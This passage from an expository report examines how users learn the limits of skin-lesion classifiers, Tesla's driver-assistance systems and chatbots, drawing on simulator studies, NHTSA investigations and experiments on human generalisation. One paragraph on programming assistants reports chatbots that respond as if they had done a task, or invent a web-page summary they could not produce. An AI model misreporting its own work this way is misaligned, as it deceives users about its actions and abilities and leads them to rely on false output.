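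Fragility to small rotations is harder to turn into advice, because a mole has no right way up. A user could photograph it several times from different angles and be suspicious if the scores differ, since at least one of them would be misleading. Even matching scores wouldn't prove that the prediction was right. Participants in the skin-lesion study couldn't try this because their images were fixed, but the original SkinSplain program lets people rotate, blur and brighten an image and see how the prediction changes.

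Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing a known failure can require data that is expensive or hard to get, and can cause other failures. Until developers fix a failure, describing it to users can help them. To keep the descriptions accurate after an update, Cabrera and colleagues propose testing each new version and giving users new descriptions with it.

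## Driver assistance: limits stated in the manual

People in the skin-lesion study could look at each picture for as long as they liked. A driver using an assistance system may have only a few seconds to remember a warning from the manual, recognise that it applies and take over.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as types of road, weather, speeds and traffic. For example, a lane-keeping system's domain might be motorways with clear markings, in daylight, at up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer chooses these limits, and they need not match the conditions in which the system makes mistakes. The system can make mistakes on a sunny motorway and work well on a country road outside its domain. A driver who tries such a road a few times without trouble may conclude that the limit isn't real.

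SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 4, the car drives without supervision in the conditions it was designed for and must bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue. TechSpot places Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2 and Waymo's driverless cars, which operate within mapped areas, at Level 4. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The driver of a Level 2 car has to catch its failures on the road, while a Cybercab passenger can't take over and can use knowledge of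 where the car fails only to decide whether to get in.

### The limits in one manual

Drivers can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on any type of road, including city streets, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In the Model Y manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* gives examples of situations in which the driver may have to intervene or the system may perform badly:

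- pedestrians, cyclists and other road users
- unprotected turns across fast traffic, turns with several lanes, and merges onto busy, fast roads
- lane changes at the same time as another vehicle
- narrow roads with oncoming or double-parked cars
- debris, and unusual objects sticking out of vehicles, such as ramps or open doors
- construction zones
- sharp curves, particularly at speed
- low light, rain, snow, fog and direct sun

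A driver can recognise most of the scenarios Tesla lists, but together they cover so much of ordinary city driving that they hardly help anyone decide when to be more careful. Tesla adds that the list is only a fraction of the possible scenarios, and that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal. This warning gives drivers a good reason to supervise the car all the time, but they can't use it to foresee a particular failure.

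The same manual describes the older, simpler features more precisely. According to Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, is for controlled-access highways. Above 80 km/h, the cruise control may not brake when the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. A driver who remembers this can leave a larger gap and be ready to brake when the car ahead changes lanes.

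### What drivers learn from a description

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the study and a follow-up. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks, all using the same system. Beforehand, 17 read a correct description of the system, 17 read one that left out the system's problems, and 17 read one that included problems that never occurred.

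The researchers also recorded how often drivers completed a visual side task. A driver who expects trouble should watch the road and do less of the task, so task completion measures foresight more directly than a questionnaire about trust. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after the system had failed once in that kind of situation.

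Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. It kept falling in the idealised group. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems started with less trust, but it grew as they drove. These results should somewhat reassure manufacturers who worry that a frank description will put customers off.

Over the three drives, all the groups' mental models became more like those of the correctly informed group, but problems that drivers had read about and not experienced tended to fade from their mental models. Drivers were less alert to these problems by the second drive. The same thing happened in the follow-up, in which 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times in two months. Most of their learning happened on the first drive, and it levelled off after the fifth, or about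 3.5 hours of driving.

A driver can safely forget an imaginary problem, but can't tell it from a rare one. If a real limit matters on one drive in 500, about 90% of drivers won't have encountered it after 50 drives, and their experience will suggest that they can ignore the manual's warning.

Knowing a system's limits can also affect what drivers do in an emergency. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

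### "Informed safety"

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, proposed the term "informed safety" for telling drivers a system's safety limits and some of the reasons for them. Their script explained, for example, that a cheap camera works poorly in rain, snow and fog, and may miss a light-coloured object against a bright sky. They hoped that people who understood the reasons would recognise other situations where the system might fail.

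The 48 people who completed the simulator study sat in the front passenger seat of an automated car, holding a button that triggered an emergency stop. Each full drive took about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly turning into the car's path. One version of the system could handle one of the five hazards, and the other could handle four. A necessary stop earned 200 points and an unnecessary one lost 200. A crash lost 10,000 points and ended the drive. Thirty-three people heard about the system's capabilities and limits between their two drives, and the other 15 never did.

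| | Weaker system, before | Weaker system, after | Stronger system, before | Stronger system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system | 32% | 65% | 54% | 71% |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| People who crashed | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 6 or 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The paper gives two different crash averages for the first drive with the stronger system. The fall in crashes and the rise in unnecessary stops were both statistically significant with the weaker system, but neither was with the stronger one. Under the game's scoring, each user of the weaker system lost about 440 points from the additional stops and avoided losing about 6,200 from crashes. On a real road, though, an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

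Some of the increase in unnecessary stops may come from the study's design. Everyone who used the weaker system crashed on the first drive, which ended the drive early and left less time to press the button. Practice may also explain part of the fall in crashes. The uninformed group can't be used to check this, because Khastgir and colleagues report how that group's trust changed but not how often its members crashed.

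After the briefing, people gave almost the same trust rating to a system that failed on four hazards out of five as to one that failed on only one. The researchers interpret the ratings as a sign of better calibration, but in Lee and See's terms they show poor resolution. This is possibly because the researchers had defined trust as confidence that the system does "what it says on the box", so a weak system with an accurate label deserves a high rating. The crash figures are therefore better evidence that the briefing helped. They also show its limits, since most crashes happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all.

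### Autopilot on the road

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and found three main patterns in the remaining 467:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
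- In 145, the car left the road where there was little grip, for example because the road was wet.
- In 111, the driver had accidentally turned off Autosteer by moving the steering wheel, and the car left the road.

The low-grip crashes are the clearest cases of use in unsuitable conditions, which NHTSA notes were outside Tesla's recommendations. The drivers may never have read the recommendations, may have forgotten them, or may have decided to take the risk. Crash records can't show which, though each would call for a different remedy.

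The frontal crashes have less to do with knowing the system's limits. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel about 150 metres, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82% of the incidents with data on braking, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Knowing that Autopilot might not stop for a turning lorry would have given drivers a good reason to watch the road, but anyone who was watching could have seen the lorry without knowing that.

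NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is plausible, but late braking shows only that drivers weren't paying attention, which also happens when they know the risks. Tesla did not learn of every crash, so NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate, and the figures don't show whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall.

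### What the recall changed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot, acknowledging that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update intended to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

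In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes alone don't show that the update failed, since even an effective update would not prevent every crash. It is more worrying that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports.

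### Names that suggest fewer limits

Most drivers see a system's name before its manual, if they read the manual at all. NHTSA criticised "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and noted that other manufacturers generally use words like "assist" or "team". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name, and it avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

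Tesla dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading because the system doesn't take over the whole driving task. By October 2026, the system was called "Tesla Assisted Driving" on the company's European websites. In the United States, it was still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026). On its German page, Tesla still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision.

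Buyers have also sued Tesla over its self-driving claims. Tesla has asked a US appeals court to decertify the classes of buyers, arguing that there is no proof that all of them saw the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

None of these decisions was based on an experiment that changed only the system's name. The closest evidence comes from Beggiato and Krems, whose idealised description of a system left drivers unprepared for its first failures. A better name may prevent some of this by reminding drivers to supervise, but a name is too short to warn them about stationary vehicles or wet roads.

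### Teaching drivers or enforcing the limits

A manufacturer can build a limit into the car rather than rely on drivers to remember it. The car can keep the system from switching on outside the conditions it was designed for, and a camera can check that the driver is watching the road. Whether this is possible depends on the limit. The first column below comes from Tesla's manual, and the other two are rough judgments.

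| Limit | Can the driver recognise it in time? | Can the car enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autosteer is for controlled-access highways | Yes | Yes, using maps and location |
| A blocked camera can disable features | Sometimes | Yes, the car shows a message and features may be unavailable |
| Cruise control is unsuitable for slippery roads | Often, though ice can be hard to see | Partly, using temperature and wheel slip |
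| Cruise control may miss a stationary vehicle when the car ahead moves away | Yes, if the driver watches for it | Not reliably, because detecting the vehicle is what fails |
| Full Self-Driving may swerve in normal conditions | No | No |

The case for enforcement is that it also protects drivers who never read the manual or have forgotten it. A driver who can't switch on Autosteer on a city street doesn't need to know that it is unsuitable there. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, US accident investigators found that Tesla had failed to limit where drivers could use Autopilot, according to Day on Torts' *Investigation into Self-Driving Car Crash in Florida*. Monitoring the driver also helps with failures that nobody has listed, including a sudden swerve, because an attentive driver can respond to them.

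Enforcing driver attention works only if the requirements are strict enough. Autopilot already had a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored its alerts lost the system for the rest of the drive, but NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for attention. Manufacturers can also eliminate some sources of confusion, which helps drivers more than explaining them in the manual. On Autopilot, turning the wheel switched off Autosteer but could leave the cruise control running, whereas other systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance and then resumed it automatically.

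Teaching is most valuable for the limits that the car can't detect. If a camera misses a white lorry against a bright sky, nothing triggers the software to switch off, but a driver who knows about the problem can be ready. Correctly informed drivers in the simulator looked up before the first failure, which is what supervision requires. A driver who knows the limits can also plan around them, for example by taking over before a construction zone. If the system can't be engaged in fog, the driver could assume that everything is safe whenever it can be engaged, unless someone has explained otherwise.

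Autopilot's crash record is a reason to put enforcement first. Many of the drivers had several seconds to see the hazard, and better knowledge would have helped them only if it had made them look. Regulators can also require a built-in limit and test it. Germany's agreement with Tesla included such a limit as well as the new name. The system may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed up to 50%, according to Lambert.

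Teaching drivers about a system's limits could be more effective if it continued after they read the manual. Because drivers forget warnings they don't use, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* recommends periodic reminders on the car's display. A car that detects heavy rain could show what its system does badly in rain, when the driver needs to know. The simulator studies didn't test this, and drivers might start to ignore a reminder that appears every time it rains.

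## Chatbots: guessing from a few answers what else the system can do

A carmaker can at least list the roads and weather its engineers designed for, but no manual could cover every question a person can type into a chatbot. Users have to work out the limits themselves, usually from a handful of answers. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a university physics problem will probably trust it with school mathematics, but may not conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

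Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. In slightly different notation from theirs, it is:

b(q | s, M)

M is the model, s is a question the person has seen it answer, and q is another question. The value b, between 0 and 1, is the person's belief that M will answer q correctly. A person whose b was 1 for every question M answers correctly and 0 for every other question would know M's error boundary exactly.

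### How one answer changes expectations about another

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people through Prolific, an online service that recruits research participants. Each person read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections for testing language models, and included law, literature, and puzzles chosen because models did poorly on them.

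In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the pairs for the next stage. Because of this selection, the resulting 18,972 examples can't show how often one answer changes a user's expectations in ordinary use.

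It does show that people generalise in regular ways. On a test set, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether people would change their beliefs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple predictor given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. If a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, people's expectations for a hard chemistry question probably stay the same, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them.

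People's inferences can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. People who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about income and saving became more confident that the model could do a line of basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem.

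### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions, but users choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as:

Σ u(q | M) · t(q, M)

Here u(q | M) is the share of the user's questions to M that are question q, and t(q, M) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the model's accuracy on the questions the user chooses to ask it.

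Their example compares two models that both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may well trust it with all of mathematics. In the table, the user has ten questions of each kind, and the payoffs are again 4 cents for accepting a right answer and −16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

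| Model | What the user gives it | Accuracy in use | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Arithmetic only | 10 of 10 | $0.40 |
| Second | All the mathematics | 20 of 30 | −$0.80 |
| Second | Everything except single-variable calculus | 20 of 20 | $0.80 |

The second model is at least as good on every question, and a user who knew its error boundary would earn twice as much from it, but a user who guesses wrongly is better off with the first. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models, some choice of questions produces a reversal like this, as long as neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. They don't prove that people would choose those questions.

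Accuracy in use also does not count the ten extra questions that the second model gets right. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, the overconfident user would earn 40 cents from the second model, the same as from the first. So the harm depends on how much a mistake costs.

To test this on real models, the researchers gave each one a score that rewards belief in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. A right answer contributes b and a wrong answer contributes α(1 − b), where α is the loss from a mistake divided by the gain from a right answer. A user should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This is the earlier break-even threshold, L/(L + G), which is 80% for the 4-cent and 16-cent payoffs. The table shows three of the eight models.

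| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. One likely reason is that people see a better model give more right answers, so they expect it to do well even on the questions it gets wrong.

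The reversal is very small, though. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions they got wrong, with only one or two percentage points between them. That difference rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The calculus argument is the more lasting contribution because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

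### Expecting an AI to find the same things hard

The calculus user wrongly assumes that a model that can do the harder subject can also do the easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system.

In their account, a person judges an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil. The pupil has a single level of ability and each problem has a level of difficulty. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This works well for school tests. The trouble comes from the difficulty that the person has in mind:

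perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 the person sees accurately what is difficult for the AI, and at 1 they judge it entirely by human standards.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. They asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The figures in the table are approximate.

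| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a random person | 85% | 30% |
| Expected success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT's real success | 80% | 80% |

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, although they still thought it would usually succeed. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. As problems got harder, their estimates for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as estimates for a random person. This may be because they thought of ChatGPT as someone very good at mathematics, not because they only partly applied human difficulty to it. The most optimistic tenth of those judging a random person gave estimates that fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

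Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one more problem and could then revise an estimate. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy for people. With ChatGPT 3.5, the problem's difficulty for people should not have affected how much they revised their estimates.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not go as far as calling projection an error. A new user knows little about how a chatbot works, and treating it like a person may be the quickest way to form a reasonable first guess. How much that guess misleads the user depends on how closely the system's failures resemble human ones.

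### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection makes it hard to use an AI for only some tasks. A person who projects assumes that a single ability explains all of an AI's results, so they expect an AI that beats people at one kind of problem to beat them at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who projects completely will never settle on using an AI for just one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

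A second experiment tested a weaker version of this prediction. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times and found out after each choice whether it had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

The best plan is to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, which should produce 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI produces 13.2, and giving everything to people produces 10.1. Over-adoption therefore lowered the expected score only slightly here.

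For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and typed out its sample answers. The other 58 saw the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human features. A larger share of participants gave the AI everything with Morgan (34%) than with the black box (15%), and a smaller share chose the best plan (55% versus 73%).

The second result is less secure. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they didn't choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these people misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general. The difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations,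 which suggests that something more than general caution was involved. The experiment changed the name, logo, typing and wording at once, so we can't tell which change matters.

### Useless answers, sensible and strange

People also seem to judge an AI's mistakes by how human they look. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answers the question, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

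The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which the answers were equally useless but one was a much more understandable mistake. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were either understandable mistakes or strange ones. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes and 39% of those who saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, but that is only about 15 and 6 people, so the comparison of link choices is more reliable.

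Parents who saw the strange mistakes also lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy much more. Such a mistake would suggest serious incompetence in a person, but Dewey's method of matching texts can produce an odd result even though most of its answers are useful. A strange mistake may even do less harm, because a parent who asked about car seats will immediately notice an answer about baby food. The experiment measured whether parents wanted to use Dewey, but it did not test whether they could predict which questions it would misunderstand.

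### Expecting one general ability

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had already observed the assumption of a single ability in an experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). They gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AIs that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

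Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Other participants saw the real scores after every set, and their overall estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets. They also noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected scores on different topics to be far more strongly correlated for an AI than for a person, even though the real correlations were similar.

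After all 16 sets, participants' estimates for the AI were still too close to its overall average, so they underestimated it on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. The AIs were early language models, but a newer model wouldn't automatically prevent this mistake, because people made it when drawing inferences from scores they had just seen.

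Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found something similar when people switch between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used one simulated assistant for checking grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), planning trips (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). Each task had ten rounds, and participants saw the correct answer after each round.

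Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of how often the assistant was right started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the first task thinking the assistant was right 80% of the time would therefore start the second with an estimate about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished it thinking 40%. Participants then revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

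Biswas and colleagues treat it as irrational to carry any judgment of an assistant from one task to an unrelated one. That seems too strict, since a user who knows nothing else about an assistant has some reason to think that one good at trip planning is also competent at grammar. The guess was wrong in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, and it lasted longer because participants were slow to revise it. Real users face the same problem whenever they move to a new kind of task, usually without anyone showing them the correct answers.

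### Unexpected errors and unclear ones

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, failures on easy tasks should put them off more than failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected this in their experiment with the diagram-drawing tool, but average bids were 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after failures on the most complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

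There were two exceptions. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than other failures did, as measured by a questionnaire before and after the task. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures bid significantly less if the failures were on simple diagrams. The second exception comes from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a new test. Both are at least consistent with the idea that people project but don't always change their behavior as a result.

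Average bids may also not show what people learned, because participants bid on both simple and complex diagrams. Comparing the bids for each kind would better test whether people learned where the tool fails.

To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of a system's frontier, the line between what it can and can't do. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user already expects, and clarity is how certain the user is about where the frontier lies. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. Its frontier is nothing like a person's, but it is both aligned and clear because everyone expects these abilities and limits and is certain of them.

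A frontier can be unexpected and still clear. The diagram tool's failures on simple diagrams may have surprised people, but anyone could see which diagrams were simple. ChatGPT 3.5's failures on school mathematics were harder to deal with because they didn't follow how hard the problems were for people, and there was no other obvious way to tell which ones it would get wrong. A frontier can also be unclear even when users expect it, as when a user rightly expects a system to do worse on longer documents but has no idea at what length it starts to fail.

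Users need clarity to foresee failures, and alignment mainly helps them do so sooner. Li and Steyvers' experiment with reversed confidence fits this view, because many people learned the unexpected pattern, but more slowly. To study an unclear frontier, Anthis and colleagues suggest making errors random or having them depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They predict that an unclear frontier would reduce use more than an unexpected one, but haven't yet tested this.

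### Do newer models fail where people expect?

Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their figures come from an older model and don't describe language models in general. Comparisons with newer models give mixed results.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The accuracy of four small reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated with human accuracy on the same tasks at between 0.30 and 0.47. Models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions showed almost no correlation. A user who expects models to struggle where people do would therefore have some limited ability to predict where the reasoning models fail, but almost none for the other models.

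On everyday questions about cause and effect, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that 46 models generally did better on the questions that people also found easier. Human answers were a poorer guide to which questions the strongest models would get right. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 answered 90% and 87% of the questions correctly, more than the human participants did. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise reports that a problem's difficulty for people becomes a weaker guide to its difficulty for models as models get better at reasoning, because the models solve more of the problems that people find hard.

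If this continues, people who project will increasingly underestimate AI on hard problems. They may also keep trusting it too much on the easy problems it still gets wrong. This unevenness, known as jaggedness, is common in general-purpose models. These three comparisons measured what models can do, not what people expected, so none of them replicates Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. People who have used chatbots for several years may project less than the 2023 participants did.

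### Does experience teach users the limits?

One way to look for such learning is to compare skilled and unskilled users. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from between May 2023 and July 2025, on models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. An AI model rated each user's fluency, or skill at working with AI, from behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer. Other AI models looked for failures, which were visible if the user showed that something had gone wrong, for example by correcting the chatbot, and invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but hadn't met the user's need.

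The table converts Potts and Sudhof's results into shares of all conversations. It leaves out two large groups of unusual transcripts, which they also left out of most of their analysis.

| Conversations with | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible failures only | 38% | 3% |
| Invisible failures only | 14% | 21% |
| Both kinds | 12% | Under 1% |

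Fluent users ran into more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for less fluent users. When Potts and Sudhof accounted for complexity and conversation length, more fluent users were more likely to succeed. They were also more likely to recover at least partly after something went wrong.

Some of the difference in visibility follows from how fluency and visibility are defined. A user who questions answers gets a higher fluency rating, and questioning an answer also makes a failure visible. The least fluent users may have noticed more failures than the table shows and closed the window without questioning the answer.

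The transcripts also can't show that experience made anyone fluent, because the researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. The share of highly fluent users stayed very low throughout, while the share of the least fluent rose. That isn't encouraging, but new users were probably joining all the time.

Catching a failure also doesn't mean that the user foresaw it. Fluent users might be no better than others at predicting which answers will be wrong, and just check more of them. Checking does give them a chance to learn, whereas an invisible failure provides none of the feedback that students needed in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

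What users can learn also depends on how the chatbot responds to a request it can't fulfil. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found five common responses to such requests in programming conversations from the same collection of transcripts. The chatbot refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user towards a different task, responded as if it had done what the user asked, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot that can't open web pages to summarise one. A refusal reveals the limit. If the chatbot instead invents a plausible summary from the words in the address, the user may conclude that it can read web pages and rely on it again.

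## Uneven ability: why a general-purpose model's failures are hard to map

A user who catches a chatbot inventing a summary of a web page learns about only one of its limits. A similar-looking task may turn out quite differently. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group encountered this in an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released in September 2023. Some worked with GPT-4, some with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it, and some without AI.

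In one task, 385 consultants answered 18 questions that called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. In the other, 373 consultants advised the head of an imaginary company on which brand had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

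| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: quality of the work | (baseline) | 30% higher | 34% higher |
| Second task: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Second task: time spent | (baseline) | 18% less | 30% less |

The overview seems to have helped on the first task and hurt on the second, although the evidence for the harm is weaker. One possible reason is that the overview taught people how to use GPT-4 but not when to doubt it.

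Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this pattern a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. A journal formally published the study in March 2026 (Harvard, 2026), but the results describe a model from 2023. They also can't show how often ordinary work falls beyond the frontier, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that did. They show that skilled professionals can accept an AI's wrong answer on a task that most of their colleagues get right without it.

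### Known points and the gaps between them

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such failures are hard to predict. It places every task a user might bring along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that drifts up and down at random along the line (a Brownian motion), so the answers to distant tasks tend to differ more than the answers to neighbouring ones.

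The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points. Between two known points, its best guess lies on the straight line that joins them. For a task x between known points a and b, the variance, or expected squared error, is:

(x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

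Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans sag more the longer they are. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across takes 20% of their steps on the short spans and 80% on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

### When to use a tool without seeing the gaps

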